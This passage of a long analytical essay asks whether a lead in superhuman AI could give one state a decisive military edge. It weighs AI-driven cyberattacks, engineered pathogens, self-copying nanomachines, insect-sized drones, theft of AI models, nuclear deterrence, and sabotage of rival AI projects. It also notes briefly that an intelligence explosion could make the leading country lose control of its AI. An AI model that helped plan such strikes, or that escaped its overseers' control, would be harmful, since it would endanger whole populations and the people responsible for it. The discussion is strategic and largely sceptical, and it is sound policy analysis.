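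The damage might not last long either. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes. People had to repair many of the machines by hand, but nearly all were working again within about a week. A deliberate attack could do worse by erasing data or damaging equipment.

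### Would patching keep up?

AI also helps defenders find flaws. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

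Dave Chismon, a senior official at the center, still expects attackers to gain more than defenders, because attackers can use AI more freely (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). To fix a system, defenders have to get permission, take the system out of service and check that the repair breaks nothing else, and a warship at sea may wait months for new software.

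Patching also helps less against an attacker with much better AI. Suppose a radar's software has 100 usable flaws, and the defender's AI finds and fixes 60. If the attacker's AI can find only the same 60, it has nothing left to exploit. If it can find 90, including those 60, it still has 30. The curl result suggests that a better AI may find few additional flaws in software that people have already checked very thoroughly, but most military software has been checked far less than curl.

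In the long run, defenders might escape this contest by proving mathematically that a program does only what its designers intended. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. In a later DARPA project, hackers who already had access to one part of an uncrewed helicopter's computer could not use that access to take over the flight controls. AI is now very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so such proofs may become much easier to produce. They would still assume that the hardware works as described and that people specified the right behavior. A modern fighter also has millions of lines of older code to replace. A country that did this work first would be much harder to disable, even for an attacker with better AI.

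### Cyberattacks in the war in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of what hacking can do alongside an invasion. Russia did not black out Ukraine with a cyber "kill strike" in February 2022, although the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says many people expected it to. Russia did disable tens of thousands of satellite modems an hour before the invasion, including some that the Ukrainian military used, but Ukraine soon had replacements from Starlink. In December 2023 an attack shut down Ukraine's largest mobile network, with about 24 million customers, for several days, but the front line barely moved.

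One explanation, from Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), is that hackers want an attack to be fast, powerful and controllable, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. Fast attacks tend to be weak, and powerful ones tend to get out of control. For example, Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack on Ukraine spread around the world, did about $10 billion of damage and hit Russian companies too. In an article for Lawfare, Maschmeyer adds that most computers aren't built to cause physical damage, which limits the harm anyone can do through them. He concludes that events since 2022 largely fit the theory.

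Superhuman AI would weaken part of this argument. Hours of machine work could replace months of human preparation, and an AI that understood the target better might keep tighter control. It could not make an office computer explode, but a military's computers control dangerous machines.

Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, lists several probable reasons why those operations had little military effect, including Russia's own limitations, the help Ukraine received, and the nature of cyberspace and war. AI could overcome an attacker's own limitations, but perhaps not the constraints that come from the nature of cyberspace and war. CNA (2023), an American defense research organization, found that experts still disagreed about how to read the evidence after more than a year and a half of fighting. Ukraine shows what capable human hackers achieved against a defender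 with strong foreign support, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker with technology decades ahead could do.

A successful cyberattack would still leave the victim's nuclear weapons, so Hendrycks and colleagues class even a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure as subnuclear. A missile submarine on patrol has few outside connections. It mostly receives radio messages rather than sending them, and the computers that launch its missiles are not on any public network. An attacker might try to corrupt those computers years earlier, in port or at the factory, but could not be sure it had reached every submarine.

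A lead in hacking may also be short. In tests up to February 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by less than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. It warned that open-weight models might not match the best models' later jumps.

### Why a pathogen makes a poor weapon

A contagious pathogen copies itself inside the people it infects, so a biological weapon could in principle kill huge numbers of people without being manufactured in large quantities. Tanks and missiles can't stop it. Aschenbrenner suggests that progress in biology might produce weapons that spread silently and then kill on command, and that are cheap enough for terrorists to afford.

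Biological weapons may not require a large industry, but past programs were not small. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them, with no known strategic gain. In 1979 an accident at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people living nearby. AI could reduce the number of experts such a program needs, but it could not reduce the danger to the program's staff and people nearby.

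A contagious weapon is almost impossible to confine to its target. Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, although governments closed borders and airlines stopped flying. An attacker with any trade or travel would have to expect the disease to come back, perhaps having evolved as it spread. A disease that does not pass from person to person is easier to control, but the attacker has to deliver it to each target, which again requires factories and aircraft.

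Trusting a biological weapon would be just as difficult. Laboratory tests can't show how a disease will spread through a whole society, and a realistic test would start the epidemic. The attacker would have to risk its own population on a simulation of an epidemic that had never happened.

A pathogen also works slowly. People fall ill over days or weeks, which gives a government plenty of time to order retaliation. Missile submarine crews are isolated for two months or more at a time, so they would be among the last people an epidemic reached.

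The attacker might hope to avoid being identified. Deterrence depends on an aggressor expecting to be caught, and Generous and colleagues worry that AI could make confident attribution impossible. It can remain hard for years to tell whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. But a country that suffered far less than the rest because it had prepared would become the obvious suspect.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon's advisers had concluded that the weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal, and that developing them could encourage poorer countries to do the same.

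### Could one side protect only itself?

Aschenbrenner suggests that a weapon might solve the problem of aim by targeting particular ethnic groups, and gives the example of one that spares only Han Chinese. There are strong genetic reasons to doubt that this could work reliably. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin found that about 85 percent of human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them. A 2002 study of 52 populations, led by Noah Rosenberg, put the figure at 93 to 95 percent. Groups differ mostly in how common each variant is, so many people in the targeted group lack a given variant and many people outside the group have it.

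Ancestry tests work despite this because they add up small differences at a very large number of places in a person's DNA. They don't need a single trait that everyone in one group has and nobody else does. Ethnic groups are also partly social categories, and many families belong to more than one.

Even a weapon that worked exactly as in the example would be a catastrophe for its owner. About 9 percent of China's citizens, some 125 million people, are not Han Chinese. The United States could not use the reverse weapon without killing millions of Americans of Chinese descent. No country could be sure that the pathogen, as it evolved, would keep sparing the people it was designed to spare.

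Aschenbrenner also suggests that the attacker could withhold the cure from its enemy. That is more plausible biologically, since a vaccine protects people regardless of ancestry, but the attacker would again depend on production. It would need to make hundreds of millions of doses and give them to its whole population before the attack. When Covid vaccines first became available, the United States took about five months to give half its people a first dose, and it did not have to do so secretly. A vaccination campaign on that scale would alert foreign intelligence services, and a single stolen dose would help the rival develop its own vaccine. The vaccine would also have to keep working as the disease evolved.

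### Whether better AI would protect its owner

AI's effect on medicine could matter more than any of this. A country with far better AI might detect an outbreak sooner and have a vaccine before its rival, no matter who started the epidemic.

Early action against an epidemic is much more effective than late action because cases grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, they multiply about a million-fold in 100 days, but only about a thousand-fold in 50. Detecting the outbreak 15 days earlier therefore means an eighth as many cases at any given stage of the response. These figures overstate late growth, since people start to avoid one another and fewer remain to infect, but a fast response still helps.

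Designing a vaccine is already quicker than testing and producing it. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first Americans outside a trial received it 11 months later, after tests on tens of thousands of volunteers and a huge effort to make doses. Superhuman AI could shorten that time if its predictions were good enough to replace some of the trials. Factories, staff and public trust would still limit how quickly people got a new vaccine.

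Other protections, such as cleaner indoor air and good masks, would help against almost any disease that spreads by breath, even one that hasn't been identified. Generous and colleagues mention a distributed system of rapid countermeasures, comparable to civil defense. They are unsure how well it would work, and note that governments rarely pay for protection against threats that may never arrive. The United States has about six million commercial buildings and more than 140 million homes, so a program to protect them would need hundreds of millions of air filters.

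Medicine therefore favors a country with both better AI and enough industry to use it. With a long lead, that country might become much less vulnerable to epidemics than its rival. It would still suffer if its trading partners collapsed, and its rival could still attack it with missiles.

### Machines that build copies of themselves

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, popularized the idea of molecular machines that build things atom by atom. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that the laws of physics allow people to arrange individual atoms. Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines far smaller than a cell that could place atoms precisely enough to make almost any stable structure, including another assembler.

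A machine that builds things atom by atom, called an assembler, would be too slow to make anything large unless it could copy itself. In 1989 IBM researchers took about 22 hours to spell out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and a gram of carbon contains some 50 billion trillion atoms. Drexler calculated that if an assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. He warned that the first state to make this breakthrough could build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed.

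Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers could never work. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, not only the one being moved. To control them all, a machine would need several "fingers", but these would also be made of atoms and would not all fit in the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom bound firmly enough to carry might not detach at the right place.

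Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already do precise chemistry by bringing molecules together in the right position. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Smalley conceded that enzymes can do this, but said that they need water and make only the kinds of material found in living things, which do not include steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his proposed machinery would position reactive molecules mechanically, without water or enzymes.

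The exchange between Drexler and Smalley did not settle whether a molecular assembler could work. Smalley's argument about fingers is a good objection to one way of building one. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can follow instructions to make more molecular machines, but not that a dry, mechanical version would work. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies said that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines might become, and called for experiments. No one has yet built an assembler of the kind Drexler described.

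Superhuman AI could bring an answer much closer, because the laws that govern a few hundred atoms are well known and a computer can calculate how those atoms behave fairly well. The hardest step may be making the first tool, since ordinary chemistry would have to produce it. As with new crystals, a laboratory might be unable to make the tool even if the design is right.

Working assemblers would still need materials and energy. Suppose they used about 54 megajoules per kilogram, as much as an aluminum smelter. A square meter of solar panel supplying an average of 40 watts would then power the production of a kilogram roughly every 16 days. In the same time, 1,000 square kilometers of panels would power the production of about a million tonnes, the weight of ten large aircraft carriers. Limited energy would slow growth long before it reached Drexler's hypothetical numbers, but an enemy with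 ordinary factories would be far behind by then.

A short lead in self-copying machines could matter a great deal. If two countries' machines both doubled every week and one country started ten weeks later, it would have about a thousandth as many machines as the leader until the leader ran short of some resource. The design would be decisive because it would let the leader build a huge industry and outproduce its rival, even though the leader might have had no large factories at the start.

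Machines that copied themselves in the open would be as hard to control as a pathogen, and copying errors might change how they behaved. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that such machines are unnecessary. A factory with molecular tools fixed in place could do the same work and would stop when switched off. It could make ordinary weapons, which the owner could aim and test in the usual ways. To stop retaliation, the owner would still have to find submarines and recognize decoys, but could build far more drones and interceptors for the task.

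### Insect-sized drones

Aschenbrenner imagines two uses for tiny drones besides sabotaging nuclear weapons. Swarms might threaten to kill every enemy leader and official instantly, or mosquito-sized drones carrying poison might kill an entire population.

Very small aircraft already exist, but they cannot stay up for long.

| Aircraft | Weight | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hornet 3, a military scout | 33 g | 25 minutes |
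| DelFly Micro, a Dutch research drone | 3 g | 3 minutes |
| RoboBee X-Wing, from Harvard | 0.26 g | Under a second, with bright lamps supplying the power |

The smallest flying robots can fly much longer when a wire supplies the power. In 2025 a robotic insect from MIT hovered for about 17 minutes on wired power, so storing energy is a large part of the problem.

A tiny drone with 30 percent of its weight in good lithium batteries could travel about eight kilometers in still air. This assumes that 15 percent of the stored energy becomes useful work and that the wings produce twice as much lift as drag, roughly like a fly's. But the air is seldom still, and a light breeze can carry a mosquito backward because it flies at only about two kilometers per hour. The drone would also need power for a camera, a processor and a radio.

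Insects show that physics allows small machines to fly much farther than they do today. Monarch butterflies weigh about half a gram and migrate thousands of kilometers, feeding along the way. Fat holds about 40 times as much energy per gram as a lithium battery. An AI that could design a tiny, efficient engine running on something like fat might extend the range greatly. Today's limit is therefore mainly engineering, though small machines will always be slow and easily blown about.

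A larger vehicle can also carry small drones most of the way. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks that it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The attack took 18 months to prepare. It is good evidence that cheap, small machines can damage part of a nuclear force by surprise. But the bombers were parked in the open, and the attack didn't damage Russia's submarines or silo-based missiles.

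Killing a whole population with drones would require large-scale industry. China has about 1.4 billion people, so even one drone per person would be more than the number of smartphones the world makes in a year. Closed windows, nets and fans would stop many drones, and if one in ten reached its victim, the attacker would need 14 billion. Threatening a few thousand leaders is far more realistic, but nuclear powers have planned for the death of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for its commander if the government has been destroyed.

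### Mass death and victory

Winning a war means making the enemy give something up, or making it unable to resist, without losses the winner can't accept. A weapon that can only kill is poorly suited to this. If an epidemic or a swarm had already killed most of a country's people, the survivors in its submarines would have little reason not to retaliate, because the attacker would have little left to threaten. Threatening to use such a weapon would also add little, because nuclear powers can already threaten one another with mass death.

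Military superiority may also not be enough to achieve an attacker's political aims. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military power. A country emptied by disease would be of little use to a conqueror that wanted its industry or its cooperation, and more killing would not make the survivors easier to govern.

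Software comes closest to an advantage that no amount of production offsets. It takes no large industry beyond the computers that run the AI, and the enemy cannot protect itself by building more copies of a flawed weapon. An attacker can aim software more precisely than a disease, and can sometimes undo the damage in return for concessions. Self-copying machines might bring a greater advantage, but nobody knows whether they can exist. AI, by contrast, has already broken into a well-secured network, though the network was simulated and nobody was defending it.

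The advantage would be brief, however, and would leave the enemy's nuclear weapons largely intact. A country that shut down its rival's radars for three days would need enough aircraft and missiles ready to destroy the radars before engineers got them working again. If it had too few, the rival would repair the flaw and continue the war with working radars.

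## Could a rival copy, counter or retaliate before the lead is used?

A lead in weapons design gives an advantage only until the rival can copy or counter the new weapon. How much the leader can do before then depends on how long the rival takes, how long the leader needs to field the weapon in sufficient numbers, and how long the leader is willing to wait before acting.

### Twelve months ahead, three years to build

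Suppose the leader gets superhuman weapons design 12 months before its rival, and research then runs ten times as fast. A design that would normally take five years takes six months. Building enough of the weapon takes another three years, which is within the two to five years that Pimpale expects for a disarming first strike. The weapon is therefore ready 42 months after the leader's AI arrives.

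The rival's AI arrives in month 12. If the rival copies the weapon and works as fast as the leader, its copies are ready in month 54, a year after the leader's. But it could look for a countermeasure that is quicker to build. If that takes six months of research and a year of construction, the countermeasure is ready in month 30, a year before the leader's weapon.

| Leader's building time | Leader's weapon ready | Rival's copy ready | Rival's countermeasure ready | Time the rival has no answer |
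|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 7 | Month 19 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| 12 months | Month 18 | Month 30 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| 18 months | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| 24 months | Month 30 | Month 42 | Month 30 | None |
| 36 months | Month 42 | Month 54 | Month 30 | None |

Making research a hundred times faster instead of ten would change none of the figures in the last column, because research time would shrink equally for both sides. The leader gets a window only if it can build the weapon in less than the AI lead plus the rival's construction time, which here total 24 months. If the leader's construction takes three years, the AI lead has to be longer than two. Robots that cut the leader's construction to one year would help it as much as extending the AI lead to three years, provided the rival didn't have the robots too.

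Slow construction also means that a design is outdated by the time the weapon is built. The leader finalizes its design in month 6, after the equivalent of five years of ordinary progress. By month 42, when the weapon enters service, the rival's AI has been working for 30 months, the equivalent of 25 years. The weapon would therefore be the equivalent of 20 years behind the rival's best designs. The rival would still have to build those designs. The leader could update the weapon's software during construction, but if it kept stopping to improve the hardware, it might never finish.

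The example assumes that a countermeasure exists and that the rival knows it needs one, both of which favor the rival. But it also favors the leader by assuming that the rival has to wait for its own AI. A country that sees thousands of interceptors going into orbit can start digging tunnels and making decoys the same month.

Six months of training and trials would use up half of a 12-month lead, and how much longer the leading country waited would depend on politics. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and never used that time to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive strike and did not want the world to see them as the aggressor. A government that knew roughly when its lead would end might feel more pressure to act, but it would have the same reasons to hesitate.

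### Copying the weapon

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past 150 years because they have become much more complex. They compare Imperial Germany, which built a battleship to match Britain's Dreadnought, with China, which was struggling to match American stealth fighters when they wrote. Germany's first such battleship entered service about three years after Britain's.

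A rival that steals the plans for a weapon may still be unable to build it. Mauro Gilli told The Diplomat (Gady 2019) that plans leave out details and may be out of date. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and an impurity in a turbine blade or a badly tightened fastener can destroy it. Much of the knowledge of how to avoid such mistakes exists only in the experience of many engineers and workers. Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

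China's fleet of J-20 stealth fighters has since passed 300, The Aviationist (2025) estimated. According to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*, the J-20 is now entering service with the Chinese engine its designers intended for it, which on paper is more powerful than the American F-22's. The new engine's reliability is still unproven.

The F-22 entered service in 2005, so a rival with enormous industry and busy spies took about two decades to get this far. That supports Gilli and Gilli, since 20 years would be plenty of time for a leader to use an advantage. But China also ended up with more J-20s than the 187 operational F-22s the United States bought, so a leader that waits too long can find itself outnumbered by the imitation. (The United States has since bought hundreds of F-35s, a newer stealth fighter.)

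Superhuman AI could make weapons harder or easier to copy. Its designs might be even more complex, with tolerances that only its owner's factories could meet. But the know-how that thousands of people now carry in their heads would be partly in the AI itself and in the instructions it wrote for the production line, so a spy who stole the AI would get engineering expertise as well as blueprints.

### Stealing the AI

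Such a theft is quite possible at present. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any quick fix could raise them to four or five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, interviewed in August 2026, among those who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

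If the rival in the example stole the AI in month 3, its countermeasure would be ready in month 21. The leader would then have to build its weapon in under 15 months to have any time to use it before the countermeasure was ready. The rival would still need enough chips to run the AI at scale, and furnaces and machine tools good enough to make what it designs. Theft would therefore help a great industrial power, such as China, more than it would help a rival with less industry.

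Even without theft, the AI lead may be short. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect no major power to reach any AI milestone substantially before the others. Open-weight models were only slightly behind the best models early in 2026, which also suggests a short lead.

A short lead might also be too small to defeat a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. It may take an AI at level 30 to defeat a rival at level 15, though people who want to race often assume that at some level, being one level ahead is enough. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could open such a gap within months. But they point out that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

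### Counter-innovation and constant losses

Weisiger doubts that even a real technological edge would stay decisive on the battlefield, because whatever gives one side a significant advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both armies invested in jamming and simple nets.

Between advanced militaries, he adds, firepower is so heavy that no system reliably survives for long, so the leader would have to keep replacing what it lost. If the enemy destroys a fixed share of a drone force each day, the force settles at the size where losses equal deliveries. For example, a factory that delivers 200 drones a day can sustain a force of 4,000 if the enemy destroys 5 percent of them daily (200 ÷ 0.05). A better design that cut losses to 1 percent would let the same factory sustain 20,000. The force would be five times as large, but its size would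 still be proportional to what the factory delivers.

Weisiger also argues that intelligence helps less against a deliberately unpredictable opponent. If a general picks one of four routes at random, even a perfect reasoner has only a one-in-four chance of guessing it without seeing the army move. Randomness also helps hide weapons. In 1979 the United States planned to shuffle 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to aim at every shelter. This needs no AI, but it requires empty shelters to look exactly like full ones, and a rival decades ahead in sensors might tell them apart.

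Most of this evidence comes from opponents of roughly equal skill. Each army in Ukraine could capture the other's drones, understand them and respond. Weisiger expects the gap between militaries that have absorbed AI and those that have not to keep growing. His claim that the gains would be modest applies to an otherwise advanced opponent. Pimpale thinks countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. A country 30 years behind might capture a new weapon and not understand how it works.

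In his 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the answer depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. If it does, that state is vulnerable for a time. He also distinguishes breakthroughs that the rival can see from those it can't. A network of undersea drones or orbiting interceptors would be visible as it grew, but if the leader's AI suddenly got much better at analyzing intelligence the leader already collected, outsiders might not notice.

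That kind of breakthrough is probably the leader's best hope. Finding mobile launchers in existing satellite images requires building almost nothing, and the rival has no reason to start work on a countermeasure. The Soviet navy was in a similar position for years before it learned how well the Americans could follow its submarines. Even without evidence of a breakthrough, though, a rival can make its launchers harder to find by always moving them at random under cover and surrounding them with decoys.

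### Fearon's case that retaliation would survive

A nuclear-armed rival may not need to match the new weapon if it can still destroy the leading country's cities. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI, even superintelligence that only one side has, is unlikely to take that ability away. His argument has several premises, and a lead of decades would affect some of them much more than others.

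**The leader needs either a complete disarming strike or a near-perfect defense.** Fearon also considers disrupting the rival's communications, but the disruption would be temporary, so the leader would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back. The American command network has more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani, and some countries have command bunkers 700 meters underground.

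Scholars have long disagreed about whether the strike has to be complete. Winter-Levy writes that some think "winning" would be meaningless if even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons survived, while supporters of "damage limitation" see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Damage limitation has long been American policy. Better weapons can't settle this dispute, because it is about how much loss a leader would accept. But a lead of decades could reduce the expected loss enough to tempt some leaders, which weakens the premise that the strike must be complete.

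**Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right.** Suppose a strike had 1,000 essential steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The chance that all of them would succeed is only 37 percent. If every step had an independent backup just as good, that would rise to 99.9 percent. Superhuman engineering could supply many such backups, so complexity alone would not prevent a strike forever. But backups would not help against shared errors, such as a wrong count of the rival's submarines.

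Fearon also cites a stronger claim by RAND's Edward Geist that no computer could solve the problem of combining the data from all the sensors. Computer science results of that kind usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with good approximations. But the defender can make the attacker's problem harder by adding decoys. Winter-Levy says he might not go as far as Geist.

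**Nobody can test the whole strike in advance.** Fearon argues that without tests, even a brilliant AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The separate parts can be tested to some extent. For example, the side with the lead could secretly predict where each enemy submarine was, then check the prediction when the submarine came home. Several years of correct predictions would be good evidence that it could find them. But it could not learn in advance what the rival would do in the minutes after noticing the attack.

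Those minutes matter because a state can launch its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could shorten this time by using submarines to fire low-flying missiles, which would cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes. AI could also find software flaws that the attacker could use to confuse or delay the warning system, though Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack it outright. An attacker relying on such flaws would be risking its cities on a cyberattack and a strike that had never been tested.

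A lead of decades does little to weaken this premise, but the premise shows only that a leader could not be confident the strike would succeed, not that it would fail. Governments have started wars on worse odds. Weisiger points out that Germany's invasion of France in 1940 would have gone badly if the French and British had worked out the plan sooner.

**The defender has many options, and most do not need advanced AI.** Fearon mentions decoys, random movement, disconnecting launch systems from outside networks, and paper tables of random codes to verify orders. A colleague suggested to him that if the ocean became transparent, countries could keep missile submarines in lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where no enemy submarine can follow. Some of these lakes would hide submarines better than others. Baikal is more than 1,600 meters deep, but Qinghai Lake is only about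 30 meters deep, and a satellite laser could already reach that depth in clear water.

His most troubling suggestion is that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the leading country, or hide them on the seabed, years in advance. States spend heavily to stop drug smuggling and still fail, and a bomb already in place doesn't need to get past interceptors. Finding every bomb would take near-total surveillance, which a country far ahead in AI might eventually have. The threatened state would therefore have to act early, and it would be in terrible danger if a bomb were found.

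**The defender has time to use these options.** Fearon expects a delay between any AI idea and a working force, because factories, organizations and training take time. This premise depends most on how long the lead lasts and how secret it is. It holds comfortably if the leader needs three years of visible construction, but may fail if the leader makes a hidden advance in sensing, or if AI and robots cut construction to a few months.

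Fearon also objects to arguments that let people imagine any power for AI that physics allows, including control over the minds of enemy generals, because then no defense is possible and there is nothing left to discuss. He compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. It is fair to ask for a mechanism, but a lead of decades would probably include weapons that nobody can describe yet, just as no admiral in 1900 could have described an atomic bomb. Fearon's argument is strong against the known routes to a disarming strike, but it is little help in judging unknown ones.

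### North Korea as a test

The United States and North Korea are already nuclear rivals with a technology gap of decades. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, 61 years after the United States, and its first ICBM in 2017, about 60 years after the first American one flew. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea have had very little success coercing North Korea on matters it cares about, even though their combined economy is 1,000 times the size of North Korea's.

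North Korea is the best real evidence that an old, small arsenal can withstand a huge lead, though its nuclear weapons may not be the only deterrent. Its conventional weapons could do great damage to Seoul, and the United States would have to take China into account in any war. The United States has also never tried a disarming strike, so no one knows whether one would work. But American leaders are evidently unwilling to risk it, even though their lead in technology is about as long as the one that Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce.

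### The balance of nerves

Winter-Levy says in the interview with 80,000 Hours that once both sides can destroy each other's cities, a confrontation depends less on the "balance of power" than on the "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of nuclear war has the advantage. Fearon compares the change to replacing a wrestling match with an auction in which each side bids the risk it will accept. A much stronger wrestler can win without caring much about the prize, but in an auction the weaker side can keep raising its bid.

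Superior weapons would do little to force a nuclear state to give up its territory or government, because it would care more about those than any rival could, but they could help a great deal in conflicts elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A country that won the AI race might therefore win one proxy war after another, even if every rival's arsenal stayed intact. The loser could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the rest of the world.

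In the South China Sea, an advantage that no amount of production offsets could be both real and usable. If China had weapons that made American ships useless there, the United States probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war to get them back in. Taiwan is a harder case, because China and the United States might both care enough to keep escalating.

### How the deterrent could erode

Aschenbrenner and Pimpale both describe ways to disarm a nuclear rival, but these need a great deal of construction, which would give the rival warning. Pimpale accepts that the rival could then expand its arsenal, but thinks this might work only for a time, because the leader could build more cheaply.

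Goldstein and Salib are undecided about whether a rival could retaliate. They note that nuclear weapons are old, simple technology that can work without modern computers or networks, but they are less sure about the systems that carry launch orders. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch, so assassinating the president with a drone might delay retaliation until someone established who was in charge.

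A government that feared this could give more people the authority to launch, or install a "dead hand" that fires the arsenal automatically unless someone keeps sending a coded message to cancel the launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, though accounts differ on how it worked. Such measures might preserve the deterrent through a long AI lead, but Goldstein and Salib stress that they would make an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war much more likely.

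They also suggest that a desperate state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a stockpile hidden in a remote part of its own territory, which no missile defense could prevent. That threat is weaker than it sounds, because in the usual models of nuclear winter the cooling comes from the smoke of burning cities, and exploding a stockpile in a desert would produce little smoke.

### Acting on fear

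States may react to a lead that doesn't exist. In the Kreps and colleagues collection, RAND's Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about advanced AI matters more for peace than how close anyone is to building it. If a government expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage, it may attack first, even if the expected weapon would never have worked. Mueller cites Japan, which went to war in desperation in 1941 because the alternative looked worse.

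In the example with assumed dates, the danger would be greatest before month 42, when the rival would see the weapon under construction and might not trust its own countermeasure. Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. They also see reasons for restraint, since attacking a nuclear power over its computer research would be extraordinarily risky, and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

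Officials and executives have stressed the stakes. President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so, according to a September 2026 news report cited by Rendall and colleagues. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, concluded that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, statements like Trump's and Zuckerberg's could help start such a race. Mueller advises a country in the lead to avoid overselling what AI can do for its military.

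*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a common cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and later trust it too little. The leading state might attack because it trusted its AI's list of targets too much, or a rival might relax because earlier warnings had come to nothing. According to the article, states that are confident they can retaliate are likely to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. By that reasoning, submarines that could survive a first strike would make a dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically, less tempting.

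### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should use this fear. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centers. If every government believed this, none would try to race ahead.

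Sabotage would shorten the AI lead directly. In the example, delaying the leader's project by six months would cut its lead from 12 months to six. But sabotage has to come early, because Pimpale warns that once the lead is large, the leader will already have trained sufficiently capable AI and could store copies of it anywhere.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the plan deserves study but could only slow AI progress for a while. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let people train powerful AI without huge data centers that a rival could bomb. They also worry that better computer defenses could stop sabotage and hacking from working, leaving missiles as the only option. A government might then fire them at a data center because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way there. The threat works only if rivals share the belief that superintelligence is extremely dangerous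 or decisive, and that belief could also drive them to war.

A treaty limiting interceptors, satellites or military computing would be safer. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, since only its rival would gain. But the leading country might have more reason to sign if the alternative was a rival hiding nuclear weapons in the leading country's harbors. Inspection would be difficult because, as Vaynman and Volpe point out, civilian and military AI look much the same, and telling them apart would expose both sides' secrets.

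### Riding out the transition

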